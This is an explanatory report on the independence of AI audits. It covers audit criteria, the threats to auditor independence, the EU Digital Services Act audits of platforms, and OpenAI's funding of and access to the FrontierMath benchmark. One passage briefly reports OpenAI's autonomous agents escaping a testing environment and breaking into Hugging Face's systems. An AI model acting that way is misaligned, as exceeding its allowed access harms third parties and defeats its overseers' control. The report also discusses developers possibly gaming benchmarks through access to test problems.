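# Auditor independence for AI systems: who sets the criteria, who approves the auditor and which financial ties are disclosed

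## What makes an AI audit independent

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company that makes it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. The practice comes from older fields, mainly financial auditing. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates the modern history of auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. Shareholders had money in businesses they did not run, so they needed someone other than the managers to vouch for the figures.

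People who buy, insure or regulate AI systems cannot see how the provider (the company that makes or offers a system) built and tested it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes momentum to require audits and related assessments, and cites recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union. But an audit helps outsiders only if the provider could not arrange the result, and calling something an audit does not guarantee that. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field, found that AI audits are so poorly defined that outsiders struggle to verify a company's claim to have had one.

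*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and evaluating it against criteria. A related vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), adds that the requirements come first, because an auditor who does not know them cannot tell which information to collect.

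Some related activities lack part of what makes an independent audit. Providers do internal testing themselves, usually to improve the product, and may measure a result without judging it. Another organization carries out an outside evaluation, but it too may only measure something, such as how often a model helps with a cyberattack, without deciding whether the result is acceptable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats an audit as a more demanding kind of assessment, in which a qualified party gives assurance that a company's claims are accurate or that the company meets the applicable standards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) likewise holds that an effective external audit needs an outcome people can act on, such as pass or fail. Certification goes further than an audit. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) uses an ISO/IEC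 definition, under which a third party formally attests that a product, process, system or person meets the requirements. An audit can lead to a certificate, but many audits end in only a report.

### First-, second- and third-party checks

Auditors are usually described as first-, second- or third-party, depending on their distance from the provider. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a first-party check is one the provider performs on its own product. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital thinking of buying a medical chatbot. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An outside consultant's work still counts as first-party if the consultant acts on the provider's behalf and under its control.

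The definitions of these labels vary. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a proposal for AI audits in the European Union, classes the developer's contractors, including the big accounting firms, as second parties and reserves "third party" for organizations with no contract with the developer. An accounting firm that a provider pays to audit its chatbot could therefore be a second party under this proposal and a third party under another scheme. If the provider directs the work, the audit would be first-party under ISO/IEC's definition. The classification of regulators also varies, as ISO/IEC gives product regulators as an example of second parties, while ISO counts audits by regulatory authorities as third-party audits.

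A reader therefore doesn't learn much from seeing "third-party audit" in a press release, and would learn more from knowing who made each decision that produced the result.

### Six decisions

An audit consists of three decisions: which criteria the auditor measures the system against, including the threshold for passing; which evidence the auditor examines; and what the verdict is.

ISO accepts an organization's own policies as audit criteria, so an auditor can accurately confirm that a company follows rules it wrote itself. The international standard that accountants use for checks on matters other than past financial results, reissued as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022), requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Complete criteria leave out nothing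 that could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of people relying on the report. Under the standard, auditors should also consider who selected the criteria, and an audit is treated as more likely to serve a rational purpose if its intended users helped select them.

Evidence is harder to make independent of the provider, because the provider owns most of it. *Benchmarking Is Broken*, a position paper on AI testing, names selective reporting by model developers as one source of hype, and an auditor who sees only what a company selects faces the same problem. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varied what they could see, and found that the value of internal access depended on the task. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and more computing power helped more than access to the model's internal calculations.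 That access was decisive for detecting whether the developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different input. The experiment used small, purpose-built classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a commercial chatbot, but the result suggests that restricted access does the most damage when an auditor has reason to distrust the company.

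An audit's independence also depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays and who may publish the results. In what this report calls the company-pays model, the audited company selects the auditor and pays the fee. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) argues that this model puts independence at risk because the auditor hopes for repeat business. Letting developers choose the auditor can be a problem even without a fee. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that they may pick auditors who are especially favourable to them, or draw from a narrow group. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that a provider can compromise a voluntary audit by insisting on reviewing the report before release. The hiring-software company HireVue instead required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read its audit results.

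A 2026 investigation shows how a company can hold several of these decisions at once. OpenAI's autonomous agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. This arrangement gave OpenAI a say over the questions, the evidence and the published text, though nothing in the account suggests that the researchers were careless or dishonest.

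### How the choices change a result

Suppose an auditor asks a medical chatbot 1,000 everyday health questions, about colds, sleep and vitamins, and gets 12 dangerous answers. The auditor then asks it 200 crisis questions, from people describing an overdose or chest pain, and gets 30 dangerous answers. The audit has to report one rate of dangerous answers and compare it with a limit, and the candidates for that limit are 2% and 5%.

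| Question set | Dangerous answers | Rate | Limit of 2% | Limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions only | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% | Pass | Pass |
| Crisis questions only | 30 of 200 | 15% | Fail | Fail |
| Both together | 42 of 1,200 | 3.5% | Fail | Pass |

The chatbot is the same in every row, and nobody has falsified a figure. It passes under either limit when tested only on everyday questions and fails under either when tested only on crisis questions. When tested on the combined set, it passes under the looser limit and fails under the stricter one.

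The combined error rate depends on the mix of questions. If a share *s* of them are crisis questions, and the chatbot keeps the same error rate on each kind, the overall rate in percent is 1.2 + 13.8*s*. In the combined set *s* is one sixth, which gives 3.5%. The person who assembles the test can get the chatbot under the 2% limit by keeping crisis questions below about 5.8% of the total, or under the 5% limit by keeping them below about 27.5%.

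A provider could defend a low share of crisis questions in good faith. If only one real question in a hundred comes from a person in crisis, the chatbot would give dangerous answers to about 1.3% of a representative sample and pass. But a million such questions would include 10,000 from people in crisis, and 1,500 of those people would receive a dangerous answer. No mix of questions is neutral, and Gasser et al. (2026) make the general point in *AI's Measurement Trap* that metrics are always partial and contestable. The auditor could set a separate limit for each kind of question, and this chatbot would then pass on everyday questions and fail on crises. That is probably the most useful result for a hospital, but setting separate limits is also a choice of criteria, and the provider has an obvious reason to prefer a different one.

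The verdict also depends on judgment, because someone has to decide which answers are dangerous and which are merely unhelpful. If a lenient reviewer reclassifies 18 of the 42 answers as unhelpful, 24 still count as dangerous, the combined rate falls to exactly 2%, and the chatbot meets a limit of "no more than 2%".

### Independence and the five threats to it

ISO/IEC distinguishes impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome, from independence, which is freedom from another party's control or authority. An auditor that depends on the provider for next year's income can still be impartial, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether it is.

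The code of ethics from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2024) requires auditors to be independent in two ways. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity or objectivity had been compromised. Independence in appearance is the more practical requirement for AI audits because a regulator can check contracts and shareholdings but not an auditor's state of mind.

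IESBA sorts the dangers into five threats. The examples below apply them to the auditor of the medical chatbot.

A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest may sway the auditor. For example, the audit firm might earn a third of its income from the provider it audits, or its lead auditor might own the provider's shares. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron accounting scandal as a warning about auditors who draw most of their revenue from a few large clients.

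Self-review occurs when a person or firm audits their own earlier work. If a firm designed a chatbot's filter for overdose questions last year, it would be criticizing its own work if it reported serious problems with the filter this year.

Advocacy means promoting the client's position to the point where objectivity suffers. An audit firm that has argued to legislators that the client's chatbot needs no further regulation will find it awkward to report that the chatbot fails in 15% of crises.

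Familiarity comes from a long or close relationship. An evaluator who has worked beside the provider's safety team for three years may too readily accept the team's explanation for a strange result. *Outsider Oversight* reports strong evidence that familiarity leads auditors to make judgments that favour their clients. But auditors also learn how the company works over those years, so frequent rotation reduces expertise.

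Finally, intimidation covers actual or perceived pressure. For example, the provider might hint that a critical report would end the evaluator's early access to its next model.

The last threat on the list deserves more attention in AI than its position suggests. A company that needs a financial audit cannot easily deny the auditor access to its books, but a volunteer evaluator has no such protection. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and only sometimes for funding. An evaluator who refuses all payment avoids the financial pressure but may still be under pressure to keep that access.

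### What the provider should control

The argument for taking these decisions away from the provider begins with the provider's incentives. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, says companies are likely to judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would, and concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough. According to Brundage and colleagues, a company has to judge whether its own product is safe enough to release while competing on speed and market position, and its safety staff come under pressure to narrow the scope of their tests or sign off early. They add that cohesive teams tend to suppress doubts, which an outsider is better placed to raise.

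Several tests are defensible in the chatbot example, and even a company acting in good faith will get a flattering result if it prefers the most flattering test. Letting every company set its own test also hurts careful providers, because a careless one can make the same safety claims at lower cost and buyers cannot tell the two apart.

Providers have a serious case for keeping some control, partly because they know their systems well. The chatbot's provider has the usage records, knows which versions behaved badly and may already have a list of failures. NTIA found that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, at least in 2024. This is a good reason to let the provider propose tests and to require it to share what it knows. It is a weaker reason to let the provider choose the final questions, because an auditor can use the provider's suggestions and add other questions.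 Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria rather than validate an approach the company has already picked.

Confidentiality is harder to answer, because the chatbot's records contain people's medical worries and the model is a trade secret. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary query access can let outsiders extract training data or build a cheaper copy of a model. Auditors in other industries examine such material on the company's premises under strict agreements and publish only their conclusions. Some redaction seems unavoidable, but its scope matters. A right to remove specified secrets protects the company's legitimate interests, whereas a right to remove anything non-public, like the one OpenAI held in the Hugging Face investigation, could cover almost any unwelcome finding, since a new finding is non-public by definition.

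The provider also has to act on the results, because nobody else can repair the model. Mökander notes a tension that financial auditors have never fully resolved, which is that an audit presupposes independence but works best when the auditor and the provider cooperate. Two trade associations, one for software companies and one for insurers, warned NTIA that firms would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments. The argument is self-serving but plausible, and it supports keeping internal testing private alongside an independent audit. It also supports showing the provider a draft so that it can correct factual errors and start on repairs, but not giving the provider a veto over the verdict.

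On balance, the provider has a strong claim to supply evidence, protect particular secrets and correct mistakes, but a much weaker claim to set the audit's threshold, select its sample or approve its conclusion.

Laws and proposals on AI audits rely mainly on three remedies to enforce this kind of division. The first is minimum standards for the three decisions inside the audit, which are how auditors set criteria, gather evidence and justify a verdict. These standards also govern publication if they cover the report. The second is approval of qualified auditors by a government or a professional body, which restricts the choice of auditor, although the provider may still pick the one it likes best from the approved list. The third is disclosure of conflicts of interest, which informs readers of the fee and any other ties but doesn't change who pays the auditor.

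## Platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires the largest services to undergo outside audits. Article 37 applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated as "very large". The provider must commission and pay for an audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met all its duties under the Act's third chapter, which range from answering users' complaints to protecting minors, and followed any codes of conduct it has signed.

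Much of what these auditors examine is AI. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems, the algorithms that select what each user sees (Article 27), and must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling (Article 38). They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content, including risks from their algorithms (Articles 34 and 35).

The European Commission designated the AI chatbot ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, with a deadline of January 2027 for complying with the extra duties (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). The law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the total at 28 designated services. ChatGPT's designation is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen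 and Lemoine, in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), note that most people use the chatbot in other ways. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the question is unsettled.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

Article 37's most precise requirements for auditors concern independence. An audit firm must not have sold the provider non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to sell any in the 12 months after it. The firm may not audit the same provider under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. It also needs proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics, shown mainly by following codes of practice or professional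 standards.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the detailed audit rules, gives examples of services that disqualify a firm, including consulting on internal controls, maintaining the platform's software, moderating its content as a subcontractor and testing its compliance for internal purposes. Auditing a platform's financial accounts does not disqualify a firm from also performing its DSA audit.

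These limits are a sensible defense against auditors reviewing systems they helped build, but they do much less about an auditor's hope of being hired again. A company is not allowed to promise a bonus for a clean report, but it still chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the following year. The ten-year limit won't force out any of the first auditors before 2033.

Article 4 of the Delegated Regulation leaves the provider to check whether its auditor qualifies, so nobody outside the company has to approve the choice. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European non-profits that investigate algorithms, objected to this in *The DSA’s Delegated Acts should strengthen a diverse auditing ecosystem* (2023), pointing out that the DSA has a far more elaborate procedure for vetting academics who want platform data. The technology trade association CCIA Europe also objected. In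 its *Feedback on the Digital Services Act’s Draft Delegated Regulation* (2023), it called putting the whole burden on providers ineffective and disproportionate, and wanted them to be able to rely on auditors' certifications, accreditations and declarations about themselves.

An audit report must include a declaration of interests, evidence of the auditor's qualifications and the contract between the auditor and the provider. The regulation requires that contract to set out responsibilities, deadlines and how disputes will be handled, but does not require it to state the fee. The provider then publishes the report after removing anything it considers confidential or dangerous to security or users. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics feared that this would amount to a "carte blanche" and asked for someone to oversee the redactions.

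### How the provider came to set the yardstick

Many DSA duties use imprecise words such as "timely", "frequently" and "proportionate", which someone has to turn into criteria an auditor can measure. The Commission changed its approach to this between its draft rules of May 2023 and its final rules of October 2023.

Deloitte's *Rules for external audit under the EU's Digital Services Act* says the draft required auditors to reach one of three conclusions on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A conclusion was "positive with comments" if the auditor recommended improvements that did not affect it. The draft also let auditors apply criteria that differed from the provider's own "benchmarks" for compliance, and a positive conclusion reached that way was also "positive with comments".

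The European Commission received 44 replies to the draft of its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). According to the accompanying memorandum, audit firms said they would struggle to establish criteria independently if neither the providers nor a third party supplied any. They worried that results might not be comparable and that writing criteria could compromise their independence. CCIA Europe argued that auditors could not define criteria or interpret the law at all, and that the first audits should leave out any duty that was still too vague. The audit firm Mazars (2023) agreed that auditors should not be responsible for the criteria, but wanted the Commission or an independent body to write common ones. Auditors would use each provider's criteria until the common ones were ready.

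In *Feedback on draft EU Delegated Regulation Ares (2023) 3171302*, the academics Broughton Micova and Calef (2023) expected a few global audit firms to end up setting the standards for the whole law. They thought these standards could be low, since auditor and client both gain from keeping costs down. They proposed that each audit contract state how the parties interpreted every duty, and that the contracts be available with the reports so regulators could review the interpretations and have them revised.

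The final text gave the platforms and audit firms most of what they had asked for. Before the audit starts, the provider gives the auditor the "benchmarks" it uses to monitor its own compliance, and under Article 10 the auditor defines the audit criteria "on the basis of" this information. A conclusion of "positive with comments" now covers remarks about the provider's benchmarks, whereas the draft had referred to the use of different benchmarks. Deloitte told clients that "any suggestion that the auditor can or should substitute its own criteria" had been removed, and that the change matched the recommendations of numerous audit providers and platforms. It added that management and its chosen auditor could explore what kind of remark the auditor would make, and when. That advice is in tension with the regulation's preamble, under which a provider should not guide or otherwise influence the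 auditor's conclusions.

In effect the Commission adopted Mazars's stopgap without setting up anything to replace it, though the memorandum mentions standards as a possible later addition.

"On the basis of" could still mean that the auditor starts from the company's benchmarks and corrects them where they fall short. That would fit Article 8, which has the auditor conclude whether the provider complied with the legal obligation and doesn't mention compliance with a benchmark. But under the preamble, if an auditor finds the provider compliant "according to the benchmarks reported by the audited provider" and has remarks about those benchmarks, the right conclusion is "positive with comments". On that reading, a company that meets its own lax benchmark will pass with a comment.

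### The first round

Nineteen providers published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the audits. EY's clients included Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat, Pinterest and Google Search. KPMG audited TikTok and AliExpress, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn and Booking.com. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting.

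For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel read most of the first audit reports and used EY's work on Facebook and YouTube as his main examples. In the Facebook report, EY's "audit criteria" were copied from the text of the law, followed in some places by "management's definition" of a term. Holznagel had expected the auditors to explain what they thought each duty required. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation" by EY, and EY stated that Meta was responsible for "making interpretations, defining ambiguous terms". Holznagel found no instance in which EY substantively interpreted the DSA or explained why one of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

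The result of an audit can depend on how the platform defines the law's terms. Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints about their moderation decisions in a "timely" way and to reverse wrong decisions "without undue delay". Facebook defined both terms as within 72 hours. In an invented example, an auditor samples 200 complaints and finds that Facebook dealt with 190 of them within 72 hours but only 120 within 24 hours. If the auditor allows up to 10% of answers to be late, Facebook passes under its own definition, with 5% late, but would fail under a 24-hour definition, with 40% late.

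Seventy-two hours may well be reasonable for a company with so many complaints to handle, but Facebook's approach to repeat offenders is harder to defend. Article 23 requires a platform to suspend, for a "reasonable period of time", users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's penalties started at seven infringements in a year, with a 24-hour geo-block, which cuts off access in a particular territory. Under this definition, someone could post manifestly illegal material six times a year, every year, and never qualify for suspension under Article 23, though Facebook might still act against the account under its own terms of service. An auditor who adopts the definition will check whether Facebook blocks people at the seventh infringement, and can truthfully report that it does without ever having to ask whether six is already frequent.

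Holznagel calls the threshold surprisingly friendly to infringers. He could do so only because the audit rules had required the definition to be disclosed, which is a real benefit of the first round of audits. Article 22 also requires platforms to deal "without undue delay" with notices from "trusted flaggers", expert bodies that report illegal content, but the report showed that Facebook had not defined the phrase for these notices. Without a definition, an auditor who refuses to interpret the law has no standard for assessing compliance.

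An auditor reluctant to interpret the law can also miss a problem that is easy to find. Non-governmental organizations had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not preserve a user's choice of a feed without profiling. EY did not raise this. It had never said that Article 38 requires an effective choice, so it had no reason to reopen the app and check whether the setting had lasted. Holznagel found little sign of ambitious testing elsewhere. For example, EY said it checked that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content by inspecting "a submission" and seeing that a confirmation went out.

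### What the auditors left out

EY reached no conclusion on 14 of the DSA provisions that apply to Facebook, and KPMG left out six for TikTok, in each case because the Commission was already investigating the company. Both sets included the central duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, as well as the provisions on protecting minors and giving researchers access to data. EY said the investigations might produce "potentially significant contrary evidence", so it could not be sure that it had enough information.

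The firms had coordinated this position. EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, another large accounting firm, all belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition. Albert describes a position paper in which the group advised auditors that, in many such cases, they should not reach a conclusion on any duty under investigation. He suspects that the worry is liability, since an auditor who finds a platform compliant could face legal or professional trouble if the Commission later finds an infringement.

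Holznagel considers the omissions illegitimate, because nothing in Article 37 explicitly lets an auditor skip a duty that a regulator is investigating. EY could not blame a lack of access either, because it wrote that Facebook "cooperated fully" with its requests. The Delegated Regulation gives the auditors some support, since it allows for cases where an auditor cannot reach a conclusion with enough confidence and has to explain why, but that provision is for auditors who tried and could not get the evidence. The regulation also requires auditors to run tests where there are reasonable doubts about a duty. Holznagel argues that an official investigation is itself a ground for doubt, so it should have made the firms look harder. Auditing these duties does risk contradicting the Commission, but readers can understand that an audit conclusion is an opinion on the evidence available at the time.

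Algorithms were another gap in the audits. Holznagel points out that EY, in its YouTube report, expressly declined to vouch for how the platform designs, runs and monitors its algorithms, reasoning that they may not work consistently as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn had similar statements. EY did inspect the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender system and confirmed that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. That check is useful for a disclosure duty like Article 27, but it is little help in judging whether the system spreads disinformation or encourages compulsive use, the kinds of risk Articles 34 and 35 cover. Holznagel calls the disclaimer a white flag, and it is hard to disagree, because the risk that an algorithm won't work as intended is the best reason to audit it.

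When assessing systemic risks more generally, most auditors checked procedures. Platforms must carry out an extra risk assessment before they launch any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. Albert found at least three reports, on AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, in which the auditors recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this. To tell a company that it should have assessed a particular feature, an auditor would have needed its own view of what counts as a critical impact.

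### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting took another approach with X. It issued conclusions on the company's systemic risk duties even though the Commission had opened proceedings in December 2023, partly over X's handling of those risks. Two of these conclusions were negative. FTI reported that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks on its service. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but did not provide it. FTI also criticized X for assessing its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a protection. The policy leaves more borderline posts up but limits how widely they spread, and FTI expected X to consider whether leaving them up also created risks.

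X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. In its published response, it cited the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X hired BDO for the second round of audits, published in late November 2025. BDO followed the industry group's guidance and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

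| Platform | First-round auditor | First-round conclusion on systemic-risk duties under investigation | Second-round auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | EY | Withheld | EY |
| TikTok | KPMG | Withheld | KPMG |
| AliExpress | KPMG | Withheld | A different firm |
| X | FTI Consulting | Negative on two provisions | BDO, which withheld its conclusions |

Albert infers that X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to stay silent. That is plausible, but nothing he cites proves it. Companies change auditors for many reasons, regular rotation can protect independence, and AliExpress also changed auditors even though its first had withheld judgment. One audit is also weak evidence that FTI is a better auditor than the accounting firms, because X may comply less than other platforms. The case does show that a company with a bad audit could choose its next auditor from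 a group of firms whose policy on such cases was already known. No rule required X to explain the change or to get anyone's consent.

The other 17 of the 19 providers kept their auditors for the second round. Each year's audit must also cover whether the provider complied with Article 37 the year before, including the rules on hiring an independent auditor, so a returning firm has to assess its own earlier engagement. The Delegated Regulation only requires the firm to explain what it did to stay objective.

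### Should auditors interpret the law?

The accounting firms' approach is easier to defend than its results suggest. In ordinary assurance work, management states that the company meets certain criteria and the auditor tests that statement. Mazars wanted the DSA rules to require such a statement and to name ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard, as the basis for the audits. On this view, an auditor who writes the criteria ends up reviewing its own work. CCIA Europe added that professional standards forbid auditors to give legal advice, and that different auditors would interpret the same article differently, making their reports inconsistent.

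Holznagel argues that the DSA itself supplies the audit criteria. Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA, and an auditor who adopts Facebook's definition of "frequently" is assessing compliance with Facebook's interpretation of it. He reads the provision on "benchmarks" narrowly, as allowing the auditor and the company to use compatible metrics but not allowing the company to decide what its duties mean. He accepts that auditors would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, and thinks the disagreement would help regulators and the public work out what the law should require.

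Under the profession's own standard, ISAE 3000, an auditor should test a company's definitions before using them. The standard expects someone to supply the criteria, but it also requires those criteria to be complete and neutral. An auditor cannot decide whether a threshold of seven infringements is a neutral definition of "frequently" without some idea of what the word means.

The self-review argument is mistaken because judging a company is different from advising it. EY would have been checking its own work if it had recommended the threshold of seven and then audited Facebook against it. A firm that forms its own reading of the law and compares the company's conduct with it is judging the company, as a tax inspector does. One complication is that an auditor whose conclusion isn't positive must make recommendations, so a firm that recommends a stricter threshold this year will check the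 result next year. But the same is true of recommendations about paperwork and internal policies, which the accounting firms made without apparent difficulty.

CCIA Europe's point about consistency is stronger, since it would be unfair for a platform to pass with one auditor and fail with another on the same facts. But leaving the definitions to providers doesn't solve this, because it gives every company its own standard, and there are far more designated companies than audit firms. Common criteria from the Commission or an independent body, as Mazars proposed, would be fairer than either arrangement, and auditors wouldn't have to invent rules or take them from clients.

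Auditors could do better even without common criteria. Article 14 requires terms and conditions to be written in clear, plain and intelligible language. In its audit of X, FTI applied specific readability tests and disclosed its benchmark, so readers can object if they think it too strict or too lenient. Where no such measure exists, an auditor could publish its own interpretation of the law beside the company's definition and comment on the difference, which the final regulation clearly permits. Holznagel is right about what Article 37 demands, and although the firms understandably want clearer rules, they should still use the powers they have.

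### The third round and the Commission's review

The Commission had not formally addressed the withheld conclusions when Albert wrote about the second round of audits. It has relied on its own investigations for enforcement. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, and by December 2026 its DSA fines totalled €870 million, 86% of which was imposed on the shopping platforms AliExpress and Temu (Scott, 2026, *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*).

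Platforms published a third round of risk assessments and audits in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has built a searchable library that connects to AI assistants, so outsiders can compare the reports across companies and years. This makes the companies' definitions easier to find, but the companies still set those definitions themselves.

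The Commission's review of the whole Act, due by November 2027, could lead to a change in the rules. On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week call for evidence, covering how companies comply and what part outside groups should play in enforcement. Any change would probably come too late for ChatGPT's first audit. Under the Delegated Regulation, the audited period begins four months after designation, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that date, by about January 2028. Most of the audited period will therefore have passed before the review is due, and OpenAI will probably supply the "benchmarks" for its own first audit.

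## Benchmarks tied to AI developers: FrontierMath, Chatbot Arena and ARC-AGI-3

In AI research, a benchmark is a standardized test that gives models a score, whereas the DSA's audit rules use the word for a measure of compliance. Developers put benchmark scores at the top of their launch announcements, and customers, regulators and auditors use them as evidence, although a score is not an audit verdict. A developer with some control over the questions, the test conditions or the choice of which scores to publish can therefore influence an audit before it begins.

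### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch introduced it in November 2024 with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. Epoch kept nearly all the problems private because a model trained on a problem and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to work it out.

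Epoch did not say in November that OpenAI had paid for the work. The public found out in December, when OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25% on the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. An Epoch contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the link to OpenAI. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and acknowledged that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions.

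Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

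Epoch kept quiet in public because of a contract it had agreed to. But Epoch says the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so the contract doesn't explain why so many of them didn't know. Mathematicians who didn't know had no chance to refuse if they objected to helping an AI company. Epoch conceded that it should have been more systematic and transparent.

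None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by using the problems to choose a training method or a version of the model to release. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had used the problems this way, which is a failure of independence in appearance even if everyone behaved well.

Epoch's main safeguard was a set of 50 held-out problems, which it was still finalizing when it published the terms. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its developer has than on the held-out ones, Epoch has reason to be suspicious. The comparison is fairly weak because the held-out set is small. For a model that can solve 25% of such problems, the score on a random 50 has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 percentage points. Epoch would therefore detect wholesale memorization but could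 easily miss a boost of five or ten points. Besiroglu had also described the set as unseen by OpenAI, but under the published terms OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. A company with the questions could still pay mathematicians to solve them.

### Two scores for o3

Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that this did not make OpenAI's announcement a lie, since the results OpenAI published in December included a lower score that matched Epoch's. People remembered the 25%, which was the higher of the two figures.

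Epoch offered several innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its attempts, or let the model compute for longer on each problem. OpenAI might also have used a different set of problems, with 180 rather than the 290 in Epoch's test.

The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, while 10% on 290 problems is 29. If the larger set had contained all of the smaller one, o3 would have scored at least 15.5% from those 45 answers. Unless Epoch replaced many of the original problems, some of the gap must come from the scaffold, the computing time or the model.

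If a safety rule had applied to any model that solved 20% of FrontierMath, o3 would have been over the limit by OpenAI's headline figure and well under it by Epoch's. Such a rule would have to specify the scaffold and the computing budget as well as the score. A company may still fairly report what its model can do with a lot of computing power, and the higher figure may be more useful for judging dangerous abilities.

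### Epoch's funding and disclosures today

In its clarification, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information. Its page for the hardest problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and mentions a fuller conflict-of-interest statement.

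Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, most of them with amounts. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor and gave about $26 million in 2026. The page also lists clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch says that it considers whether it will have full editorial independence when it chooses partners, and it discloses that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. This is a lot of disclosure for a small research group. The main gap is that the client list has no amounts, so readers can't work out what share of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI. That share matters most for assessing the self-interest threat, though the size of the grants suggests that it is modest.

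Two of the 2026 engagements with OpenAI concern the tests themselves, including a "FrontierMath Data Audit". Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems and released a second version of the benchmark in June 2026. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on the corrected Tier 4. A score that high may have been impossible on the old version, because a correct answer is marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong.

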